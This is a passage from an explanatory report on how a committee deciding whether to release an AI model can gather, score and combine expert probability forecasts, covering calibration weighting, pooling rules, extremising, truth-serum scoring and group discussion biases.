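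Some answers looked inconsistent. One expert gave a figure one third of the one the researchers had supplied for a world without AI. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability. Either expert may have had a good reason, such as believing that AI tools would hinder the gang, or may have lost track after dozens of questions. A chair should ask about answers like these before using them.

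The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best estimates were further from the group average. The correlation varied from almost none (0.08) for one expert to 0.8 for another. This variation suggests that one committee member's "80% confident" may mean something quite different from another's. The correlation doesn't measure accuracy, though, because an expert with better information might be right to give a narrow range far from the average.

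Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Completing one such model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so a committee with two weeks could use the same steps only for the few questions its members disagree on most.

### Asking language models instead

Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity specialists. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantity estimates were as much as 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the estimates, the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times larger with the human estimates than with the model's. A committee that checked only the probabilities would have thought the two sets of estimates agreed.

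Lorenz and Fritz reran both cyber exercises with panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the malware study, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from the more worried human group by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6.

In the ransomware study, both panels gave strangely low figures for the ransom. According to the instructions, 30% of victims pay, and those victims pay $550,000 each. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two figures to get $165,000, although the question was only about victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. A committee could use language models this way to find ambiguous questions before giving them to busy people.

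Agreement within a simulated panel is poor evidence. In the ransomware study, forecasts from different characters played by the same model were 2.4 points apart at first, and feedback cut the gap to 0.5. Forecasts from the same character played by different models were 4.8 points apart at first and still 4.4 apart after feedback. Most of the apparent consensus therefore came from using the same model for different characters.

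Lorenz and Fritz also tested their panels on questions with known answers, such as how often a particular AI agent had succeeded on a set of security tasks. The two models' estimates correlated strongly with the true figures (0.91 to 0.98), but their ranges contained the true figure only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Skill at predicting test scores also may not extend to predicting what criminals will do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also raises a concern about circularity, because the system that estimates the danger has the same kind of design as the system under review and may share its faults.

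### Testing the experts first

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by their performance, which he called the classical model and described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). The experts first answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each quantity, they give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

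These three values create four intervals. Over many questions, the true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45%, between the middle and high values 45%, and above the high value 5%. If sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i and pᵢ is the expected share, Cooke measures the mismatch over N questions as 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ). He then uses a chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, and this probability is the expert's accuracy score.

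Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. The true values fall in the first expert's four intervals 2, 8, 8 and 2 times, so four fall outside her ranges when about two should. Her mismatch is 1.8 and her score is 0.62. For the second expert, five true values fall in each interval, so ten fall outside his ranges. His mismatch is 20.4 and his score is about 0.0001.

An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the accuracy score by a second score that rewards narrow ones. The second score usually varies much less between experts, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

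Cooke chooses the weights to fit the test questions, so the weighted average is bound to look good on them. Robert Clemen raised this problem in 2008 and found little advantage for the weighting when he tried it on questions left out of the calculation. Abigail Colson and Cooke responded in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017) by setting the weights with some of the questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and two colleagues later showed, with data on 530 experts, that differences in performance within panels were far too large to be luck. Cooke and his colleagues have done most of this work, but no other method of weighting experts by skill has evidence as good.

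It is less clear that skill on test questions carries over to events without precedent. In 2019, 22 specialists used Cooke's method to forecast how much melting ice sheets would add to sea levels up to the year 2300. Researchers could test the specialists on ice sheets today, but nobody can yet check how well their scores predict the accuracy of their forecasts for 2300. For 2050, under strong warming, the median weighted by test scores was close to the one Lorenz and Fritz obtained by weighting the experts equally.

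A release committee could write test questions about the individual steps in its forecast, such as how many days outsiders took to get past the safeguards of the company's last model, or what share of hospitals installed a recent urgent update within a week. If an engineer scored well, the committee would have reason to trust her forecast of how well the safeguards will hold. It would have much less reason to trust her estimate of the chance of $1 billion in damage, which depends on events that none of the questions covered.

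### Representing a whole profession

The US nuclear regulator has used another approach for earthquakes. In the 1980s, two large studies of the danger to nuclear plants in the eastern United States gave very different average results. In one, a single expert on ground shaking had a large effect on the average. The regulator and two other organisations set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out what had gone wrong. Its 1997 report concluded that the problem lay mainly in how the studies had used their experts, and less in the science.

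A SSHAC study aims to represent the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations, so that the result doesn't depend too heavily on who takes part. The process has four levels of increasing effort. At the higher levels, the organisers separate people who argue for a theory from people who evaluate it. Proponents present their theories at a workshop and challenge one another. The evaluators must then set aside any theory of their own and judge how well the data support each theory. A separate panel watches throughout and can object if the evaluators have ignored a defensible view.

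On a release committee, the engineer could first argue for 20% as strongly as she liked. Later, as an evaluator, she would have to say how much weight the views behind her figure and the economist's 1% each deserve, given the evidence from the whole field. It is harder to answer that question dishonestly, because the people watching have heard the same arguments.

A full SSHAC study can take years, and no AI company would wait that long. SSHAC also depends on a profession with shared data and well-tested theories. Seismologists have long records of earthquakes, while people who study harm from AI still disagree about which tests are informative. A committee might therefore struggle to decide whether a forecast of 20% is defensible or just unusual. The committee could still borrow the separate roles and the watching panel, which add only a few hours.

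### Why a track record takes so long

Experience would be slow to show which member is right. In the earlier example, ten uneventful releases favoured a forecast of 1% over one of 5% by a factor of only about 1.5. For *n* independent uneventful releases, the factor is (0.99/0.95)ⁿ. To reach a factor of 20, *n* must be at least ln 20 ÷ ln(0.99/0.95), or 72.6, so the committee would need 73 such releases.

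Suppose one committee member puts the chance of severe harm at 1% per release and another puts it at 5%. It would take about 73 releases without severe harm to favour the 1% forecast by 20 to 1, and even if that forecast is correct, the chance of such a run is only 0.99⁷³, or 48%. A single release that caused severe harm would favour the 5% forecast by 5 to 1, and it would take another 39 releases without severe harm to cancel that out. If the forecasts were 0.1% and 0.5%, the committee would need about 747 releases without severe harm to reach 20 to 1. Releases of similar models with similar safeguards aren't fully independent, so the committee would need even more releases than these figures suggest.

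People with track records have usually earned them on questions that were resolved quickly. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) analyses predictions by 44 superforecasters about 123 events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date in 2013. Researchers commonly rate such forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% therefore scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

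The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a member thinks an event has a 20% chance. If she says 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she says 5% to seem reassuring, it worsens to 0.2 × 0.9025 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.18.

When members forecast severe harm, their scores diverge very slowly. After a year without severe harm, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and one of 5% scores 0.0025. Members should therefore also forecast early indicators, which they can check within weeks or months. The economist gave skilled outsiders a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards, and the engineer gave them an 80% chance. If the outsiders succeed, the economist scores 0.64 and the engineer scores 0.04.

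Members could also forecast whether a rival will match the model within six months, or how many criminal users the company will catch in the first month. With 20 such questions per release, each member would have answered 100 after five releases. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts of this kind. They also recommend tying a review of plans to observable events, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks without help. A committee that already forecasts such events will know which members thought them unlikely.

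Scores can also do harm if the company rewards only the best forecasters. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes how this gives people a reason to distort their forecasts to finish in the top few places. It suggests paying a group according to its joint Brier score, which gives members a reason to share what they know.

### Questions that may never have an answer

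If a company withholds a model, a committee can't use the Brier score to reward honest forecasts of what would have happened after release, because there is no outcome to score them against. Researchers have looked for ways to reward honesty by comparing people's answers with one another.

The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a scoring method in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer it. An answer scores higher when it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of a large panel say the safeguards would fail, but everyone had predicted 25%. Each person who gave that answer scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, while those who said the safeguards would hold score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. Predicting the others' answers accurately also raises a person's score.

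This works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately expects the safeguards to fail will usually think that opinion is more common than someone who doesn't hold it would. She should therefore expect her true opinion to be more common than the panel predicts, and an honest answer to earn her the most. Prelec's proof assumes that the panel is large, that its members start from the same prior, and that people who hold the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it about the others. A five-member committee is too small, since one person can change an answer's share by 20 percentage points. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published a version in 2012 that works with three or more people for yes-or-no questions, though it still assumes a common prior. Even honest answers can be wrong, for example if the whole panel has misunderstood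 the safeguards.

Ezra Karger and three colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 for forecasts that nobody can check. Two groups work on the same question without any contact, and the members of each earn more the closer they come to the other group's median forecast. If each group expects the other to be careful and well informed, the best way to predict the other's median is to estimate the true probability.

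*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment that used questions with known answers. Some participants earned money for matching the forecasts of a separate group of superforecasters, some for matching the real outcomes, and some just gave their opinions. Those paid to match the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those who just gave opinions. They were slightly less accurate than those paid to match the outcomes, but that difference was not significant, and they spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources. However, the superforecasters themselves earned rewards based on real outcomes. When a question has no outcome, neither group can be rewarded that way, and both could drift towards whatever figure they expect to be conventional.

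Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using private information. If the engineer has concluded from confidential logs that the chance of severe harm is 20%, but knows that the other group hasn't seen them and will probably say 2%, she scores better by saying 2%. A committee that tried this method would have to give both groups the same file.

### How forecasters have done on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored some of the short-range predictions from its 2022 tournament, whose participants included superforecasters and AI specialists. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by the end of 2025, and the AI specialists 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists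 24.6%. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, though the specialists less so. Across all the tournament's subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Four results from a single fast-moving field are weak evidence of an individual's forecasting skill, because one mistake about the pace of progress would spoil all four forecasts. The institute also found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-range questions and how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run. A release committee therefore couldn't have used these scores to choose between a member who put the long-run risk at 1% and one who put it at 20%. In 2025, the institute began a regular AI forecasting panel of specialists and superforecasters, which should produce a longer record.

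AI systems have become good at forecasting ordinary news. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, an online contest, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants. On the ForecastBench benchmark, superforecasters still led in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model. The gap was closing, however. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that such contests have not yet focused on the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

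Another of the institute's studies, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), shows how much a mistaken forecast of an indicator can affect an estimate of risk. The researchers asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts didn't expect that until after 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already done it by April 2025. If it had, the experts' own answers implied a risk about five times as high as their 0.3% estimate.

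## Combining forecasts into one figure or a range

After two rounds of estimates, the hypothetical committee still has five figures for the chance of severe harm: 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The executives who read its report will probably want a single figure. Three standard rules for combining probabilities, which statisticians call pools, give 1%, 1.4% and 5.3%, so the chair's choice of rule can change the answer about fivefold.

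### Three rules and three answers

The linear pool is a weighted average. If member i gives the probability pᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

If the committee has members' scores on test questions, it could use them to set the weights. With equal weights, the linear pool is the ordinary mean, here 26.6% ÷ 5, or 5.3%.

The median is the middle forecast when the chair sorts them by size, which here is 1%.

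The logarithmic pool works with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% means odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. With equal weights, the chair multiplies the members' odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then p = o/(1 + o)

The five members' odds have a geometric mean of 0.0146, which corresponds to a probability of 1.4%. The chair would get the same answer by averaging the logarithms of the odds (the log-odds) and converting the result back to a probability.

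The choice of rule matters most when a member holds an extreme view. The table below shows two cases. In the first, the most worried member raises her forecast from 20% to 60%. In the second, her forecast stays at 20% and the least worried member lowers his from 0.1% to one in a million.

| Rule | Original forecasts | 20% becomes 60% | 0.1% becomes one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.3% | 13.3% | 5.3% |
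| Median | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

A member can gain influence under the mean by exaggerating the danger, and under the logarithmic pool by sounding almost certain that nothing will go wrong. In the logarithmic pool, a single forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled figure zero whatever the other four members think. The median resists both tactics but discards information, since it would still be 1% if the two most worried members had good reason to move their forecasts to 90%.

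### Shared and separate evidence

All three rules give an answer between the lowest and highest forecasts. This makes sense if the members read the same evidence differently, but the answer can be badly wrong if they have different evidence.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, describe two intelligence analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour by the end of the year. One learns that the country is secretly importing huge quantities of arms and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of large, unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. Someone who knew both facts should presumably put the chance above 40%.

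How much higher depends on whether the two facts are independent. If they are, the starting odds of 1 to 19 are multiplied by 8.1 for the first fact and by 12.7 for the second. The result is odds of about 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 84%, compared with 35% for the mean of the two forecasts.

The 84% comes from a multiplicative pool, which multiplies the members' odds and then removes the extra copies of their shared starting point. If they all started from odds of o₀, the formula is

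o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) ÷ o₀ⁿ⁻¹

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) recommend this kind of pool when each member's evidence is private, apart from some common background. They prefer the logarithmic pool when everyone has the same evidence. They think the linear pool can be justified as a fair way to give everyone a say, but not as the best way to use evidence.

Other researchers match the rules to the evidence differently. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, summarise earlier work as favouring linear pools for redundant information and logarithmic pools for independent sources. In principle, the chair could avoid choosing between the pools by treating each forecast as evidence and updating on all of them, but this requires estimating how likely each member was to say what they said in every possible situation.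 Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, found that this ideal method gives the same answer as the logarithmic pool under certain conditions, which they call restrictive.

Members of a release committee usually have some of their evidence in common, but not all of it. They have read the same file, but a security engineer may also have seen confidential logs. The simplest remedy is to share as much evidence as possible before combining the forecasts. If the engineer can't share her logs, the chair should say so beside the combined figure, since it may give the logs too little weight.

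### Why no rule has every good property

Suppose the committee has two members, an economist who puts the chance of severe harm at 1% and an engineer who puts it at 20%. A late test then gives a result that is four times as likely if the model would cause severe harm as if it wouldn't. If the members update before the chair averages their forecasts, they move to 3.9% and 50%, and the mean is 27%. If the chair averages first, the mean is 10.5%, and the test result raises it to 32%. The logarithmic pool gives 17% in either order.

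Statisticians call a method of pooling forecasts externally Bayesian if it gives the same result whether new information is taken into account before or after the forecasts are combined. Dietrich and List point out that without this property, someone who controls when information comes out can influence the group's opinion. A developer could do this to a release committee by holding back a test result until the members had submitted their forecasts.

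The logarithmic pool has a different weakness, which is that its result can depend on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a severe cyberattack at 19% and of a severe biological attack at 1%, while a biologist reverses the two figures. Assume at most one of these attacks will happen. Both members then put the chance of severe harm at 20%, so any sensible pool of that one question gives 20%. But if the chair pools the three outcomes (cyberattack, biological attack and neither) logarithmically, the two kinds of harm together get only 9.8%, because each member's low figure pulls down the other's high one.

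The linear pool gives 20% however finely the committee divides the outcomes. In the early 1980s, Kevin McConway, and separately János Aczél and Carl Wagner, proved that linear pools are essentially the only ones that are unaffected by how the outcomes are divided and that keep any opinion all the members share. If there are more than two possible outcomes, a committee that also wants the same result whether members update before or after pooling has to give one member all the weight.

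Christian Genest and James Zidek reviewed these conflicts in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), which is still a standard reference. Dietrich and List likewise conclude that no single method suits every case. A release committee can avoid the problem with the logarithmic pool by defining severe harm in advance and pooling only forecasts of whether it will occur. It can limit the problem with the linear pool by setting a date by which members must have seen all the evidence and after which nobody may add more.

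### Pooling the parts or the whole

The chair also has to decide whether to pool the members' final forecasts or the probabilities they multiplied to get them. Suppose one member thinks there is a 90% chance that a model has a dangerous capability and, if it does, a 10% chance that its safeguards fail. Another member puts these chances at 10% and 90%. Both members forecast a 9% chance that both happen, but if the chair averages each probability before multiplying, the result is 50% × 50% = 25%.

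The 25% is the average of four possible figures, 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, because either member could be right about the capability and either could be right about the safeguards. A chair who averages the members' estimates for each part treats the four as equally likely. Averaging their totals instead means assuming that the same member is right about both parts.

Neither assumption is obviously better. If the first member is an expert on capabilities and the second on safeguards, the best estimate may be 81%, even though that is nine times either member's own estimate. If their expertise is reversed, the best estimate may be 1%. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (2014), Dietrich and List propose pooling the probabilities of the basic events first, then using the results to constrain the probabilities of events that follow from them. This suits a committee of specialists, because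 the chair can give each member more weight on their own subject. In an ordinary linear pool, each member's weight must be the same for every event, or the pooled probabilities may be inconsistent with one another.

Averaging forecasts step by step can also lower the combined figure. The economist and the engineer earlier split their forecasts of a $1 billion cyberattack into three steps. Averaging their probabilities for each step and multiplying the results gives 50% × 50% × 30%, or 7.5%, while averaging their totals gives 10.5%. The chair should therefore choose a method before seeing the forecasts, when nobody knows which method will give the more convenient answer.

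### Extremising

Forecasters often find that a pooled probability becomes more accurate if they push it away from 50%, an adjustment called extremising. They do this by multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor greater than 1. A factor of 1.5, for example, changes 70% to 78% and 30% to 22%.

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Jonathan Baron and colleagues explain why it helps to move an averaged forecast further from 50%. Random errors tend to pull the average towards 50%, because someone who should say 99% can err much further down than up. Forecasters also keep their own estimates closer to 50% because they know they lack some information, though other forecasters may have it. If ten people with different evidence each say 70%, the group may have good reason to be more than 70% confident.

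Forecasting tournaments provide good evidence for extremising. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Ville Satopää and colleagues tested their extremising rule on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it was more accurate than several widely used alternatives. The best extremising factor is less certain. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post about pooling methods, cites an estimate of between 1.161 and 3.921.

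A moderate factor of 1.5 would cut the logarithmic pool from 1.4% to about 0.2%. The lowest and highest factors in the forum post's range would give 0.7% and about one in 16 million. Tournament organisers can choose a factor that worked on earlier questions, but a release committee has no past disasters to test one against.

Extremising can move a forecast of a rare event in the wrong direction. Suppose two members start at 1%, and each then finds independent evidence of danger and moves to 5%. The multiplicative pool gives 22%, because the two pieces of evidence reinforce each other. Extremising the shared 5% by a factor of 1.5 would cut it to 1.2%, almost back to where the members started. This happens because extremising pushes forecasts away from 50%, when the group's evidence should push them away from the starting point. In geopolitical tournaments, the starting point may be much closer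 to 50%.

A committee has less reason to extremise its pooled forecast (move it closer to 0% or 100%) if members have already shared their evidence, because they no longer hold separate information that the pooled figure leaves out. A committee without a long record of resolved forecasts should probably not adjust its pooled figure.

### Preparing for the worst case

A chair rarely knows how much the members' evidence overlaps. Researchers in robust aggregation therefore look for rules that do as well as possible in the worst case. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, study two experts whose evidence is independent once the true situation is fixed. They score each rule by the average squared gap between its forecast and that of an ideal forecaster who knows everything the two experts know.

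Their rule multiplies each expert's log-odds by 0.585 and adds the results. The two weights sum to 1.17, so this is a logarithmic pool with mild extremising. Its worst-case error is 0.0255, compared with 0.0625 for the simple mean, and no rule can get below about 0.0234. The square roots of these errors give typical gaps of 16 percentage points for their rule and 25 for the mean. For the economist's 1% and the engineer's 20%, their rule gives 2.9%, the ordinary logarithmic pool 4.8% and the mean 10.5%.

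This is a real improvement, but a guarantee of 16 points is of little help to a committee deciding between 1% and 5%. The result also requires the experts' evidence to be independent, which experts who have read the same file can't assume. Chen and colleagues show that if there is no limit on how the experts' evidence might be related, no rule has a better worst case than always answering 50%, which would give the committee no useful information about a model's risk of severe harm.

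Frongillo and colleagues get around similar limits by asking experts an extra question. Suppose the economist and the engineer are estimating the damage from a cyberattack. Both have read a report that adds $50 million to the usual figure. The engineer also knows something that adds $30 million, and the economist knows something else that adds $20 million, so they report increases of $80 million and $70 million. The correct combined increase is $100 million, but averaging the reports gives $75 million and adding them gives $150 million.

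The chair can find the right total by asking the engineer to predict the economist's answer. She doesn't know about his extra $20 million, so she says $50 million, which is the part they share. The chair subtracts this from each report, leaving $30 million and $20 million, then adds it back once, for a total of $100 million. In the model that Frongillo and colleagues use, one well-chosen question per expert is always enough.

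The model assumes that the total is a sum of independent pieces and that the experts know how such pieces usually vary. Committee members will guess one another's forecasts less exactly than the experts in the model do. But asking them to guess takes only a minute, and their answers can show whether they have already allowed for their colleagues' evidence.

A pool designed for the worst case may also be badly calibrated, as Tang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*. They ask when calibrated experts can be combined into a new expert who is also calibrated. In one of their examples, three kinds of case are equally common. The first expert can't tell the first two kinds apart and says 30% for each, then 70% for the third. The second expert says 10% for the first kind and 60% for each of the other two.

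If both experts are calibrated, the second kind must have a probability of 50%, because 10% and 50% average to 30%. The combined expert can therefore say 10%, 50% and 70%, while the simple mean would give 20%, 45% and 65%. The calculation requires knowing that both experts are calibrated and which cases each lumps together. A hospital with years of records might know this, but a release committee doesn't, so a pooled forecast of 5% doesn't necessarily mean that about one in 20 such models would cause severe harm.

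### When a low forecast depends on a flawed argument

The 0.1% in the committee's list needs checking before it goes into any pool, because the member's argument for it may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that an expert's calculation only gives the probability of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

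P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the member who said 0.1% accepts a 2% chance that his argument has a serious flaw, and thinks the risk would be 5% if it did. His forecast becomes 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 0.2%. About half of the new figure comes from the possibility that he has made a mistake. The same correction would lower a forecast of 20% only to 19.7%.

A 2% chance of a serious flaw is not unreasonably high. Ord and colleagues cite studies in which hospital staff got roughly 1% to 2% of doses wrong, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Many of those were small rounding or copying errors, so they are evidence of how often people make mistakes rather than how often a conclusion is wrong.

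Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are very high. In 1954 the United States tested a nuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, which its designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

The safety analysis for a particle collider in New York put the yearly chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion. Its argument had around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The argument relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if it hadn't, nobody would be alive to observe that. They repaired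 the argument and calculated a risk below one in a trillion a year.

The correction tends to raise estimates that are close to zero because, as Ord and colleagues point out, almost any other value is higher. This holds even though a flaw in the argument could mean that the expert had overestimated the danger. It is harder to choose the risk that applies if the argument fails. The committee member could start with the average of his colleagues' forecasts, which is 6.6%.

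He could also defend a low forecast with a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument has a 2% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, both fail only 0.04% of the time. If the risk is 5% when both fail, this adds 0.002 percentage points to his forecast. Physicists similarly gave three successive reasons why any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. The legal paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) nevertheless argues that the upper limit on the collider's risk comes mostly from the chance that its safety assessment is flawed.

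The correction affects the logarithmic pool most. Without it, the member who said one in a million would have cut that pool to 0.4%. If he accepts the same 2% and 5%, his forecast rises to about 0.1% and the pool goes back to 1.4%.

### The estimates before the Abbottabad raid

In spring 2011, US officials were trying to work out whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser use journalists' accounts to reconstruct what President Obama heard. The leader of the CIA team on the case put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. Most people put it at about 80%, and some as low as 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and reportedly concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

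Friedman and Zeckhauser think President Obama should have had a single figure for the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. If the estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% seemed equally credible, he could have averaged them to get 69%. The median is 70% and the logarithmic pool is 75%, so the choice of rule would have made little difference.

The choice of weights would have mattered more. The lowest estimate came from a "Red Team" told to question the evidence, and Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that it deserved less weight for that reason. Leaving it out raises the average from 69% to 78%. Their 69% also weights each figure equally, although most of the advisers were near 80%. On the other hand, Morell was cautious because he had worked on the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, and some colleagues thought the team leader had become too attached to his theory.

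Morell said that everyone was looking at the same intelligence and that their estimates differed because of past experience. If so, there was little reason to extremise. Extremising by a factor of 1.5 would have raised the logarithmic pool's 75% to 84%, giving the president a higher probability than the evidence supported.

Bin Laden was in the compound, so the team leader's 95% came closest. But a single outcome can't show that he was the best judge, and Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against treating the raid's success as proof that the discussion went well.

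### One figure or a range

A single figure doesn't show whether committee members disagree. A mean of 5.3% could come from a committee whose members all say 5.3% or from one whose forecasts range from 0.1% to 20%. The executives would probably want to know which committee they had.

Some philosophers think a group should keep a set of probabilities instead of combining them into one. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the subject, covers this approach alongside the linear and multiplicative pools. A committee whose forecasts of the chance that a model is dangerous ran from 0.1% to 20% would report that whole range and update each figure as evidence arrived. A test result four times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it isn't would change the range to between 0.4% and 50%, which would look much wider even though everyone had learned something.

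A range that covers every member's forecast depends only on the highest and lowest, so adding a member can widen it but never narrow it. The committee's range is also too wide to settle the decision, because it includes figures that would justify full release, staged release or withholding.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range always implies a single figure when someone has to choose. In their example, 40% of the marbles in one urn are red and 80% in another. You can't tell the urns apart, and you win a prize if you draw a red marble from the one you pick. Your chance of winning is 60%. If you acted as though it were lower, you would be treating the 40% urn as the more likely one, which contradicts what you believe. If the 80% estimate is twice as credible as the 40% estimate, the single figure is about 67%.

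The argument is convincing when a committee can say how credible each estimate is. Often it can't, and treating 0.1% and 20% as equally credible is itself a judgement. *The Point Of Probabilities* objects to the whole approach in the Abbottabad case and disputes that Obama meant fifty-fifty as an estimate. On this reading, he was acknowledging that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. He did say that the figures "disguised uncertainty".

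One argument for naming a figure is that refusing to do so doesn't postpone the decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that people managing risks must often work with rough and contested probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. If the executives release the model after reading "between 0.1% and 20%", they have acted as though the chance of harm was low enough, even if nobody wrote that down.

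People also tend to adjust uncertain probabilities towards caution. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that this also confuses facts with values. An official worried about a failed raid would lower the estimated chance that bin Laden was there, while one worried about a terrorist attack would raise the estimated chance of an attack. A committee that wants to be careful should instead assign a larger loss to severe harm, so that the executives can see that judgment and disagree with it.

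A member's range can still help a committee decide whether to wait, because it shows how much the estimate might change with more evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest stating this potential change separately and in more detail. For example, an analyst might say that there is a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the compound, and that by the end of the month there is a 35% chance of confirming it, a 15% chance of ruling it out and a 50% chance of learning nothing.

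In *Analytic Confidence* (2017), Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish this sensitivity to new evidence from how reliable the evidence is and how widely reasonable opinions differ, which people also call confidence. A release committee can report all three without making its estimate less precise. It might write that the mean forecast is 5.3%, that members' forecasts range from 0.1% to 20%, that much of the evidence comes from the developer's own tests, and that a two-week test of the safeguards could change the engineer's forecast from 20% to either 25% or about zero.

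The members can treat the 5.3% as a compromise and keep their own opinions. Dietrich and List draw this distinction between a figure a group uses and one that everybody in it believes. The report should therefore list the five forecasts beside the 5.3%, so that an executive who distrusts the mean can calculate the median or the logarithmic pool instead.

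## Discussion, voting and recorded dissent

The main reason to hold a meeting, rather than have the chair average the five written forecasts, is that a member may know something that would change everyone else's estimate. Groups often fail to bring out such facts, and their voting rules affect how hard members try to do so.

### Facts that only one member knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and each of the others had four. When every student read the full descriptions, 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, each student read about only two of A's good points, although the four students together had all eight. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

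Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the best option looks worse to most members until they combine what they know. The students had been warned that their colleagues might have different information. Even so, their memory improved after the discussion mainly for the winner's good points, which most of the groups had read about beforehand.

Facts that more members know are more likely to come up in discussion, partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each of five members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all five know has an 83% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁵), while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

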